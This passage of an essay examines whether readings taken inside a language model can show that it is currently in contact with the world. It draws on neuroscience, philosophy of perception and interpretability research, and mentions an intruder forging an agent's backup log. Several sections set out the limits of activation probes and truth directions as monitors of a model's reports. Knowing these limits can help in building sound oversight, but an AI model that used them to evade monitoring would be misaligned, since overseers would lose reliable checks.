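Here r is the last estimate of the position, e is the movement that the command should produce, p is the prediction, s is the sensor's reading and r′ is the new estimate. K, the gain, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the hand was at 20 cm and the command should move it 10 cm, so the prediction is 30 cm, but the sensor reads 34 cm. With K at 0.5, the new estimate is 32 cm. With K at 1, it is 34 cm, because the sensor's reading completely replaces the prediction.

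With K at 0, the estimate is 30 cm whatever the sensor reads. If someone had held the arm still at 20 cm, the estimate would have been 25 cm with K at 0.5, but still 30 cm with K at 0. Grush suggests that people imagine movements by running the emulator offline, with K at 0, without moving. The estimate has the same format and role at every setting of K, but its dependence on the arm's current position ranges from complete to none. A researcher who reads "30 cm" from the emulator can't tell from that alone which setting produced it.

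An emulator does need contact with what it models at some point. Grush adds that the brain must slowly adjust its model to keep it accurate, because limbs grow and muscles weaken. But this contact can come before or after the emulator is used. If being able to run without contact is a mark of representation, finding a representation cannot by itself be a sign of contact at that moment.

### Place cells

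The best-studied example is in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. By recording many of these cells while a rat explores, researchers can learn how often each one fires at each location. They can then work backwards from the firing to the location. A standard decoder uses

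P(x | n) ∝ ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−T Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

where x is a location, nᵢ is the number of times cell i fires in a window of T seconds, and fᵢ(x) is its usual firing rate at x. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that all locations are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one cell fires 10 times a second at location A and once a second at B, and a second cell does the reverse. In a tenth of a second, the first cell is silent and the second fires twice. The exponential terms are equal, so the odds for B over A are (10/1)², or 100 to 1. The decoder assigns B a probability of 99%, although the calculation doesn't include where the rat's body is.

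Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson (2009), in *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience*, applied this kind of decoding to rats running on a track about 10 metres long. While the rats stood still, the decoded position often swept along the track at about 8 metres per second, faster than any rat can run. Some sweeps began far from the rat. The sweeps coincided with ripples, which are bursts of oscillation at about 200 cycles per second. Each ripple lasted 50 to 120 milliseconds, and a long sweep continued through several of them. Neuroscientists call these sequences replay and have proposed that they help animals store memories and plan routes.

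A rat's place cells can represent locations in an environment the rat has left. Karlsson and Frank (2009), in *Awake replay of remote experiences in the hippocampus*, recorded rats in one environment and then in another. While the rats were in the second, their place cells replayed sequences from the first about as often as sequences from the second.

When a decoder outputs "location B", a researcher can conclude that the cells are firing much as they did when the rat was at B. The rat may be at B, but it may also be remembering B or preparing to go there. The cells can even replay B after the experimenter has dismantled that part of the track, and the decoder would still be right about how they are firing.

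Neuroscientists use other signs to separate the two cases. While a rat runs, its hippocampus shows a slower rhythm called theta, at roughly 6 to 10 cycles per second, whereas ripples mostly occur when the rat is still or asleep. The speed of the decoded path also helps, but both signs can mislead. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity during rapid eye movement sleep*, found that patterns from earlier running recurred at about their original speed during REM sleep, when theta is also present. Someone with only the hippocampal recording could mistake the sleeping rat for a running one, while a camera above the track would show whether the rat was running.

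Theta and ripples seem to mark how the brain is using what the cells represent, somewhat as believing and supposing are different attitudes to the same content. Ripples accompany the replay of both past routes and routes the rat is about to take, and they look much the same whichever location the cells encode. Theta and ripples could instead be part of the content if, for example, ripples turned "B" into "B, earlier". Evidence for this view would be a separate signal that distinguished past from future and that later brain areas used.

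A dispute about imagination supports the distinction. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh examines an argument by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin that simple imaginings represent nothing. They argue that if an imagining represents its scene as present, it is almost always false. If it represents the scene as merely possible, it is almost always true, which makes it hard to see why some imaginings guide action better than others. Raleigh replies that a state can have content without being a claim that the content is true, as when someone wants something or wonders about it. By the same reasoning, a replay of B can be about B without being an error when the rat is elsewhere.

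Even a perfect marker of mode would be indirect evidence of contact. Theta usually accompanies running because of how a healthy, waking brain works, but it can also occur during sleep, when the animal isn't running. Hallucination raises a similar difficulty, because a person can seem to perceive something that isn't there.

### A thinker that has never sensed anything

The rat had been to B at some time. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that any possible thinker must be able to sense or have been able to earlier. A counterexample would be a "pure thinker", which has never had senses and lacks even mental imagery. The closest earlier example in philosophy is Avicenna's floating man, who comes into being in empty air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and is aware that he exists. Chalmers notes that the example is imperfect because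 the man has senses but isn't using them.

Chalmers begins his argument with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. We seem able to conceive of a mind with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what we can conceive in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference, so he considers views that might defeat it. One is that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Others are that all thought depends partly on relations to the environment, on the body or on action. He finds good support for each view as applied to some thought, but little for extending it to all thought.

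A defender of sensory grounding can answer that thinking may have a hidden nature, as water does, and that science may find that this nature involves sensing. The imagined being would then be doing something that only resembles thought. Chalmers replies that our concept of thinking is not tied so closely to the human case and that no good candidate for such a hidden nature is known, though he admits that his arguments are not conclusive. The defender can also question whether we have conceived of a mind doing arithmetic or only of a machine that produces proofs. She can also count introspection, or the text a language model receives, as a kind of sense, which would save the thesis by weakening it.

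She may do best to concede the case of arithmetic and defend the thesis only for thoughts about particular things. Chalmers already grants much of this. A pure thinker could not think "that one" of an object in view. It arguably could not think about Barack Obama or water as we do, although it could form descriptions that happened to fit them. Its thoughts about the outside world would be mostly structural, for example that some quantities stand in certain lawful relations. Chalmers thinks that if it could also exchange text, it could pick up the name "Obama" from other speakers and use it to think about Obama.

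The thesis Chalmers attacks is almost as permissive as his own view on whether thinking about something requires current contact with it. The thesis requires a capacity to sense at or before the time of the thought, so someone who has lost all her senses can still think about the sea. A stricter version requires a capacity to sense, or at least to form images, at the time of the thought, but even this does not require any contact with the sea.

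### Engagement without representation

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so the engine slows. The governor is engaged with the engine's speed in the working sense, because the arms depend on its current speed and control the valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that equations relating the angle of the arms to the speed explain this behaviour, with no need to call anything a representation. The speed is always present to the governor, so on Haugeland's definition nothing needs to stand in for it.

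In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots on a similar principle. He stacked simple layers of control, each linking sensors to motors. One layer might turn the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. The robots relied on what they were currently sensing rather than on a central map of the room.

The psychologist James Gibson had earlier argued that the light reaching a moving animal already contains much of the information it needs. David Lee, who developed Gibson's ideas, gave a neat example. An object of width w at distance d has an apparent size of about w/d. If it approaches at speed v, its apparent size grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the first by the second gives

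(w/d) ÷ (wv/d²) = d/v

which is the time left before it arrives. For a ball 10 metres away moving at 5 metres per second, the answer is 2 seconds, whatever the size of the ball. An animal that reacts to this ratio can get out of the way in time without working out the ball's size, distance or speed.

Hutto and Myin extend the idea into a general theory they call radical enactivism. As Raleigh explains, they accept that people who use language have thoughts that can be true or false. They deny that basic perception and action involve content that can be true or false. On their view, a frog's snapping is directed at flies, but nothing in the frog is true or false about a fly. They think content arises only with shared practices for using public symbols.

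Raleigh accepts that some abilities may need no representations, but thinks Hutto and Myin fail to show that ascribing content to parts of the brain is a mistake. They rely on evolutionary history to explain what the frog's snapping is directed at, as teleosemantics does, so their account has the same problems, such as whether the frog is directed at flies or at food. He also compares the brain to a pocket calculator, where describing one part as carrying the one is useful even if the calculator's symbols mean something only because people use it for arithmetic. A complete description of the calculator in terms of atoms would not make that explanation false.

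Clark and Toribio reply that these successes all come from tasks where a usable signal is present. They don't dispute the governor's engagement with speed; they argue only that such cases don't show how to explain memory or planning. A representationalist who wants more can use a looser definition than Haugeland's. The angle of the governor's arms carries information about speed, and the valve uses that information, so perhaps the angle represents the speed. The two sides then agree on every cause and effect in the machine and disagree only about whether to call the angle a representation.

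The disagreement is more substantial for a robot that makes predictions. Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* examines a network that the engineer Simon Bovet built to control simple robots. The network learns how the signals from each sensor and motor change together, predicts the signals it should receive, and moves the robot to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual signals. In one experiment it steered a robot towards a source, much as a female cricket approaches a singing male. Facchin argues that no part of the network qualifies as a representation by his opponents' standards, which require a state to be about something definite in the outside world. Bovet describes the network's activity only in terms of the robot's sensors and motors. A probe could read the state of the camera from the network, so if Facchin is right, a readable state can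 guide a robot through the world without representing anything in it.

### A small agent that loses track of its own actions

Ye's 2026 preprint *From Prediction to Self* appears to offer experimental support for separating control from readable states. It studies a small recurrent network, which carries a running state from each moment to the next. The network's task is to predict a four-channel signal. It can also act, and an action of size a immediately changes one channel by 2a.

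Ye tested whether the network had learned to allow for its own effect by disconnecting the action for 2,000 steps. The network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy. A control version, whose "actions" were random noise with matching statistics, recovered to 57.2%. In another experiment the network acted in bursts, and a linear probe tried to detect the 50 steps after each burst, when it had recently acted but was no longer acting. The probe caught only 12.3% of these moments, although Ye had trained the network to make them detectable. Ye then gave the network one extra input, a fading trace τ of the size of its actions:

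τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t−1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

The probe now caught 56.5%. Ye concludes that a system can "perfectly compensate" for its actions without encoding that it is acting.

This claim is stronger than the results support. A recovery of 74.8% is far from perfect. The network that recovered also had fixed internal weights and chose its own actions, whereas the one the probe examined had trained weights and acted at random. More importantly, the low figure concerns whether the network had recently acted. Actions took effect at once, so remembering them after they ended was of little use. Whether the network was currently acting was much easier to read. In a related experiment, a network trained to encode this reached 95.3% accuracy, and accuracy was still 94.9% after that training signal was removed.

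The 12.3% may also partly reflect the choice of probe. A more complex probe did even worse, at 1.4%, because it fell back on the most common label. Ye is the only author, and most of the results come from a single random starting point. The study is reasonable evidence that a model can predict well without keeping a readable record of past actions, but it doesn't show a system responding to a fact that its state doesn't encode.

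### What a missing feature can show

There is a reason to doubt that such a system could exist. Let F be the fact, R the system's complete internal state and Y its output, and suppose that F can affect Y only through R. Information theory then guarantees that

I(F;Y) ≤ I(F;R)

so the output can't carry more information about the fact than the state does. If the governor's valve responds to the engine's speed through the arms, the arms must carry information about the speed. Brooks, Gibson, and Hutto and Myin can all accept this. They deny that carrying and using the information has to amount to representing.

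Either representation or engagement can therefore occur without the other, but the case for representation without engagement is stronger. On almost any theory that grants rats representations, a resting rat whose place cells replay a distant stretch of track represents that stretch without being currently engaged with it. The governor is an example of engagement without representation only on theories that require a representation to do more than carry information that the system uses. It is harder for a system to engage with something without encoding it, though the encoding may take a form that a particular probe misses, as linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello.

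The encoding may also be outside the part of the system that the researcher examines. Suppose the agent that deletes old files does so by running a script, and the script checks the backup server and stops if the backup is missing. A probe might find nothing about the backup in the language model's activations, because the model only issues the command to run the script. The agent as a whole would still stop deleting files if the backup disappeared.

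## Can a reading taken inside the model tell a live fact from a stale or false report?

Suppose the agent that deletes old files has no script to check the backup server. Instead it reads a log whose last line is "backup complete". The line may be true, it may be a week out of date because the logging program has crashed, or an intruder may have erased the backup and typed the line in. The agent receives the same characters in all three cases, so a probe for whether a backup exists gives the same reading.

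### What activations can carry

Some simple probability theory shows how general the problem is. Let f be the fact, x the input, w the weights and z the activations in one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output. Let u stand for random influences such as rounding, and assume that u has no connection with f, x or w. Then

z = g(x, w, u)

where g is the computation that the network performs. If we hold x and w fixed, only u can vary, and u has nothing to do with f. So

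P(z | x, w, f) = P(z | x, w)

and, by Bayes' theorem,

P(f | z, x, w) = P(f | x, w)

If someone already has the prompt and the weights, and has drawn every conclusion they support, reading the activations should not change their confidence in the fact.

Most investigators start with less. An engineer may have only the probe's reading, and that reading can certainly correlate with the fact. But it can't carry more information about the fact than the input and the weights do together:

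I(f; z) ≤ I(f; x, w) = I(f; w) + I(f; x | w)

The term I(f; w) measures the information the weights hold about the fact's current state. The weights count as uncertain here because different facts would have led to different training text, and so to different weights. They can hold this information only if the fact left traces in the training text and has persisted, or if something else in that text helps to predict the fact's current state. The term I(f; x | w) measures the information the input adds.

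Information stored in a model's weights can go out of date, as "Warsaw" did. Suppose a shop was closed on Mondays when developers collected the training text, and shops like it have a 10% chance each year of changing their closing day. After three years, the probability that the shop has never changed its closing day is 0.9³, or about 73%. This estimate depends on how often such shops change their closing day and how old the training text is, and a probe doesn't measure either.

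*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* contains a similar argument about grammar. Let S be a sentence, T the grammatical tag of one of its words, and BERT(S) the activations that BERT computes from the sentence. Processing can't add information, so BERT(S) carries no more about T than S does. If different sentences always produce different activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so processing loses nothing either, and

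I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

Searching the activations for grammatical information can therefore find exactly as much as the sentence already contained. The same is true of searching them for information about the backup, except that a sentence usually determines its own grammar but not whether it is true.

In 2020 it was only a plausible assumption that different sentences give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. They treat the squared distance between two different prompts' final activations as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly thin set of them. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give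 the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in the thin set, and standard training never moves them into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. The proof assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't cover models that round their numbers coarsely to save memory. A developer could also deliberately make different prompts give the same activations by assigning two tokens the same vector.

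Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts from activations. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the activations at that position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining problem as computing the answer efficiently, since only one answer is correct.

A complete set of activations is therefore as good a record of the agent's log as the log itself. The activations contain evidence of the intruder only if the log does, for example because he used the wrong date format.

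*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that processing can make data more useful to a learner even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense. A model trained on many logs may pick up a pattern in a doctored line that an engineer would miss, and a probe could detect that the model has done so. This is a good reason to monitor activations, but the pattern must already be in the text.

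### A conversation that never took place

An experiment with invented conversations shows how far an internal reading can follow the input. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true answers from false ones. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each question with both possible answers. They recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a linear classifier to tell the factual answers from the others. For a set of questions, they then calculated

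margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the classifier's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall, and negative when the order has flipped.

When the prompt included a statement that it was "opposite day" and a few examples of reversed answers, the margin of a classifier trained on the plain questions became negative. The classifier might have been detecting which answer fit the context, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on both kinds of prompt to find a direction that marked the factual answer even on opposite day.

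They then gave Gemma scripted conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for basic science questions hardly changed, but the margin for chakra questions became negative, so the false answers scored higher as "factual". The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A second script, about whether the model was conscious, had a similar effect, as did a version of that conversation that Gemma had actually produced. Science-fiction stories presented as stories had much less effect.

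The reading changed with the text, even though the facts about chakras stayed the same throughout the conversation. The model also could not detect that its half of the conversation was invented, because a real history and a forged one with the same words produce the same activations.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that the model uses this direction when it answers. Still, the study is a reason for caution about checking a report against a "true" signal inside the model, because that signal can follow a misleading prompt even on matters the same model mostly got right shortly before.

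### A live sensor and a recording

Suppose an agent controls a valve and receives one signal a day showing whether a tank is full. The signal comes either from a live sensor, which is right 90% of the time whether the tank is full or not, or from a recording of that sensor's signals from another year. The tank is full on half of all days, at random, so the recording matches the tank 50% of the time. A probe reads the signal perfectly from the agent's activations. An investigator wants to know whether the signal is live, and she starts by treating the two sources as equally likely.

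Today the probe reads "full". With a live sensor, the probability of that reading is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

because the sensor is usually right when the tank is full and occasionally wrong when it isn't. With a recording, the probability is also 0.5, since the tank was full on half the days in the other year too. The reading is equally likely either way, so her odds stay even. Collecting more readings doesn't help, because any particular sequence of ten has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ in both cases.

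Now she also walks to the tank each day and writes down whether it is full.

| What she finds | Probability if live | Probability if recorded | Odds of "live" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of "full" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One reading that matches her record | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| One reading that doesn't match | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ten readings that all match | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | about 357 |

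Ten matches raise the probability that the signal is live from 50% to about 99.7%. A live sensor will often make a mistake in ten days, but even nine matches and one miss give odds of about 40 to 1 that the signal is live. Five of each, which is typical of a recording, give odds of about 165 to 1 against. The probe's readings are the same whether or not she visits the tank, and her estimate changes because she compares them with what she finds there.

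The strength of the comparison depends on what she is trying to rule out. Suppose the alternative to a live sensor is a forecast based on past rainfall, which is right on 85% of days with no connection to the tank. Ten matches then multiply the odds that the sensor is live by only (0.9/0.85)¹⁰, or about 1.8. Matches are even weaker evidence when the fact never changes. If the tank is always full, an old recording of a full tank will match at least as well as a live sensor.

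A crude recording may be detectable. If it loops every ten days, the second set of readings will repeat the first exactly, which would happen by chance with a live sensor only once in 1,024 times. A probe would then reveal the loop, but anyone could also find it by inspecting the signal, without examining the model's internals. A longer recording would not show this repetition.

### When an inner reading is good evidence

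In the example, the reading was no help in deciding whether the signal was live, but it can still be good evidence about the tank. Let q be the probability that the signal is live. After the probe reads "full", the probability that the tank is full is

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)

If the investigator is certain that the signal is live, the probability that it matches the current fact is 90%. If she thinks live and recorded are equally likely, it is 70%, and if she knows the signal is a recording, it is still 50%. An engineer who tested a thermostat's sensor this morning can reasonably learn the room's temperature from its circuit this afternoon, but she relies on the reading, the earlier test, and her belief that nobody has disconnected the sensor since.

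Researchers already make one comparison with the world when they train a probe. Chalmers points out that they need to know the ground truth, which is possible for a board game or an invented miniature world but much harder in realistic cases. He describes work by Feng and colleagues, whose probes first find names and countries in a text and then match each name to a country. The output is a complete proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This proposition is true in the miniature world that the text describes, but Greg may not exist outside that text.

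The equations also describe only one forward pass, but an agent's actions can affect its next input. Suppose it creates a file with a random six-digit name and then asks the server for a list of files. A live server will return the new name, while a recording made beforehand would contain it only about one time in a million. The agent's prompt normally includes its own earlier commands, so the model can compare the two names by itself. Its activations on the later pass may then carry strong evidence that something outside the model is responding.

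The independence result still holds, because the evidence is in the new input, where a reader of the transcript could find it. The reply also doesn't show what the agent is connected to. A simulated server would list the new file too, so an agent could be fully connected to a simulation and have no connection to the company's real files.

### Seeing and hallucinating

Philosophers of perception have argued for decades about a human version of this problem. In *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, French and Phillips (2023) describe a person who looks into a park and sees an ancient oak, and a brain in a vat whose visual cortex is stimulated so that it seems exactly as if there is an oak in a park. One tempting view is that both have the same experience, and that seeing consists of this common factor plus a suitable connection with a tree.

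H. P. Grice described a case of this kind in 1961. A woman has a clock in front of her, but her experience of a clock is produced by a neuroscientist stimulating her visual cortex. Her experience matches the scene, yet she doesn't see the clock. Grice explained that this is because the clock plays no part in causing her experience. Her experience is accurate by coincidence, like the stuck thermostat's reading in a room that happens to be at 60 degrees.

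According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), disjunctivists deny that seeing and hallucinating are experiences of the same kind, though they accept that someone may be unable to tell the two apart. J. M. Hinton, who first set out the view clearly, argued that a report such as "I seem to see a flash of light" amounts to saying "either I see a flash of light, or I am having that illusion", and need not describe any event common to both. Paul Snowdon used the idea against Grice's argument from the clock, which assumes that the woman's experience is of the same kind as the one she would have if she saw the clock. Snowdon argued that unless this assumption is part of our ordinary concept of seeing, the case can't show that the concept requires a causal connection.

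Many disjunctivists are also naive realists, who hold that the oak is literally part of the experience of seeing it. French and Phillips compare this to a marriage, which has both spouses as parts and couldn't exist without them. M. G. F. Martin argues that naive realism best describes how experience seems to us when we reflect on it. He holds that if a hallucination involves the same brain activity as seeing an oak, its conscious character consists only in being indistinguishable, by introspection, from seeing an oak. When someone sees a tree and thinks "that tree", her experience lets her know which object she means. John Campbell argues that it can do this only if the tree itself is part of the experience.

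John McDowell is mainly concerned with knowledge. He argues that a person who sees the oak has a better reason to believe it is there than someone hallucinating, because the fact that it is there is manifest to her. If she had only the common factor to go on, her reasons would be no better than the hallucinator's.

Most philosophers on the other side are representationalists, who hold that an experience represents the world, correctly or incorrectly, as being a certain way. Scott Sturgeon replies that a person will duck, reasonably, whether she sees a rock flying towards her or hallucinates one. The obvious explanation is that she is in the same kind of state in both cases. Tyler Burge argues that disjunctivism contradicts the science of vision, which groups perceptions together with matching illusions and hallucinations. French and Phillips answer that vision science explains the processing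 that causes and supports experience, and that naive realists can accept all of it while giving a different account of what the experience is.

Another objection is that if the right brain activity is enough to produce a hallucination of an oak, it should produce the same kind of event when an oak is present, because the tree's presence doesn't take anything away. Seeing and hallucinating would then have something in common, even if seeing also involves more. Martin's restrictive account of hallucination is partly meant to answer this objection, but many critics find the account too thin. Mendelovici (2022), in *Attenuated Representationalism*, reports David Papineau's related complaint that disjunctivists must accept differences in consciousness that introspection can't detect, which strains the concept of consciousness.

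Some philosophers take a middle position. Michael Tye suggests that the content of an experience of an oak has a slot for an object. When someone sees the oak, it fills the slot. When she hallucinates, the slot is empty, but her experience still represents the same properties (brown, broad, leafy). Mark Johnston holds that a person who sees and a person who hallucinates are both aware of the same pattern of qualities, but that a real object has those qualities only in the case of seeing.

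The dispute is about conscious experience, and the case of the file agent doesn't depend on whether a model has any. The agent's common factor is uncontroversial because it is just the activations. A disjunctivist could add that keeping track of a backup involves the real server as well as those activations. But the difference would then lie outside the activations, where a probe can't detect it.

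An engineer with a probe gets the same number whether the fact is live or the report is stale or false, so she can't use that number to tell the cases apart. Disjunctivists have an argument that a perceiver may be better placed. French and Phillips note that being indistinguishable may work in only one direction: a person who hallucinates can't tell that she isn't seeing, but it doesn't follow that a person who sees can't tell that she is. On McDowell's view, too, only the person who sees has the better reason. Even if they are right, this advantage belongs to the perceiver and doesn't help an engineer who has only the probe's number.

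### Content that depends on the object

A reading taken inside the model might still show that the model is in contact with an object if the content of the model's state depended on the object being there. Anyone who read that content would then have learned that the object was present.

There are good arguments that content can depend on things outside the thinker. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone understood the chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect that seems to matter (the water in human bodies isn't essential to the example). Yet when they said "water", the person on Earth was talking about H₂O and her double was talking about XYZ. Philosophers call content narrow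 if it depends only on the thinker's internal state, and wide if it also depends on her surroundings.

Suppose two companies run copies of the file agent with identical weights, and both logs contain exactly the same text. The activations are then the same too, but "the backup" refers to the first company's files in one case and the second company's in the other. A probe that outputs "the backup exists" can't show whose backup it is.

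Gareth Evans's version of the idea comes much closer to requiring contact. Someone who looks at a cup and thinks "that cup is empty" is thinking about a particular cup, and on Evans's view the thought depends on a continuing supply of information from it. If she is hallucinating, there is no cup for the thought to be about, so she only seems to herself to have a thought of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this view can lead to disjunctivism. If seeing a cup has a content that depends on that cup, a hallucination can't have the same content. If experiences with different contents are also different kinds of mental state, seeing and hallucinating are different kinds. Burge accepts that experiences can refer to particular objects but rejects the second premise, because he thinks one kind of state can have different contents on different occasions.

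Suppose Evans is right, and a robot with a camera has a feature whose content is "that cup is empty", where "that cup" picks out a cup in view. If the feature has this content, there is a cup and the robot is receiving information from it. But an investigator can't learn this from the feature alone. As with the robot vacuum cleaner, a matching recording from yesterday would produce the same activations, even though the robot would no longer meet the condition for thinking about a cup in view. To know that the feature has this content, she must already know that the robot is receiving information from a cup.

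If content depends only on the model's internal state, a probe may be able to read it, but the content will be the same whether or not there is a cup. If content also depends on the cup, it may guarantee contact with the cup, but the probe reads only the internal part of what determines that content. A detailed theory of content doesn't solve this, because an investigator could use it to identify which outside conditions to check but would still have to check them.

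The robot might reason that it is thinking about that cup, that such a thought requires a cup, and that there must therefore be a cup. The argument is valid, but a robot watching the recording would reason in exactly the same way, so the robot can't use it to tell whether it is watching the recording. McDowell accepts the corresponding point about people. Someone can know that it looks to her as if there is a cup without knowing whether she is hallucinating, but to know that she sees a cup, she must also know that she isn't hallucinating.

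Papineau's work suggests that narrow content may not be true or false by itself. As Mendelovici explains, Papineau holds that conscious experience is purely internal, and he asks what could connect internal features with conditions in the world that would make them true. In his view, an experience has such conditions only because of its surroundings. Mendelovici replies that internal features can still count as contents, and that an experience is true if the world is as those contents present it. The argument is about consciousness, but a similar question arises for a probe. If Papineau's approach is right, the numbers inside a model don't even amount to a claim about a cup when considered apart from what the model has been connected to. If Mendelovici's is right, they might, but someone would still have to look at the table to find out whether the claim was true.

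### Names and the dead

Depending on an object also doesn't always mean depending on it now. On a view made famous by Saul Kripke, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because speakers have passed it on since people first used it for him. If he had never existed, the name would not mean what it does. But Aristotle has been dead for more than 2,300 years, so nobody who uses the name today is in contact with him.

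*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's argument that names in a language model's output can refer because they inherit their reference from the training text. But the paper adds that inheritance does not explain what kind of internal organisation would let that reference guide the model's behaviour.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that a person can use "Aristotle" competently without causal contact with him, but they reject the same conclusion about language models. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to give them meaning and that models lack the right ones. One of their examples also shows that a speaker may not know exactly what her own words report. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she later repeats this without knowing whether the bat is an animal or a piece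 of sports equipment. What she has reported depends on what the first speaker meant, so examining Sita's own state would not reveal which kind of bat it was.

A text-bound model's link with Warsaw is more like Sita's link with the bat than a person's link with a cup they are looking at. Even if an investigator established that a feature's content depends on the city, they would still have to find out whether anything that happens in Warsaw today could change the feature.

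## Is the model using the represented fact now, and does it take it to be true?

Even if a feature is about Warsaw, the model may not be using it for the current task, or may be using it only to continue a story. The feature's content therefore doesn't show whether the model is using the fact now or takes it to be true.

### Stored, active and in use

Chalmers applies his distinction between dispositional states, which are stored, and occurrent states, which are active, to people as well as to networks. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. When she is awake and actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is occurrent. Similarly, a model converting a recipe from ounces to grams can have Poland's capital stored in its weights while its activations contain no information about Poland.

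A fact can also be active without affecting the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) describes a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model can't yet determine which fact will be needed, so it retrieves much of what it has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago. Later processing picks out basketball, and the active information about Chicago isn't needed for the answer.

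A stored fact therefore can't meet the active-use condition for engagement until something activates it, and an active one may not meet it either.

### "It is raining" in a report, a story and a conditional

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining in Warsaw. People can relate to the same proposition in different ways, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. A reader will normally believe that it is raining in Warsaw when a weather report says so, and imagine it when a story describes it. If she reads a message saying that the match is off if it is raining in Warsaw, she only supposes that it is raining, to see what would follow. Someone with a dry garden might want the proposition to be true, and a forecaster might give it a probability of one in four.

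A probe for rain in Warsaw could give the same reading on all three prompts, but the difference would appear in what the model does next. An assistant packing for someone's trip to Warsaw should add an umbrella after the report but not after the story, and it should check the forecast after the message.

Many features represent less than a whole proposition. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the agent that deletes old files, a log entry containing only the word "backup" would be of little help, because the engineer would need to know whether the agent believes that a backup exists or has the goal of making one.

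### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides detailed evidence about which contents are active in Anthropic's Claude models and what they do. The study drew on global workspace theory, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain does most of its work in specialised systems and broadcasts only a few contents to all of them. According to the theory, people can report those contents, hold them in mind and reason with them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for contents with a similar role in Claude and took no position on whether it has experiences. Axios, which covered the announcement on 6 July in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), also noted that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything.

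Their method starts from the idea that people can put such contents into words. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations h at one token position t would alter the final layer's vector at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The model's matrix W_U converts its final vector into a score for every token. Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives one direction for each token. On average, a small push in the "spider" direction raises the score for "spider", now or later, more than an equal push in any other direction. Averaging matters because a push might produce "spider" in one sentence for reasons peculiar to that sentence. At any point in a run, the researchers can list the tokens whose directions best match the current activations. They call this tool the Jacobian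 lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such sensitivities.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the study, includes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appeared in the lens's list at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. After that, the list shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". Neither the prompt nor the expected answer contains "spiders", so the lens seems to have found an intermediate step.

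To test whether Claude uses such steps, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the activations:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

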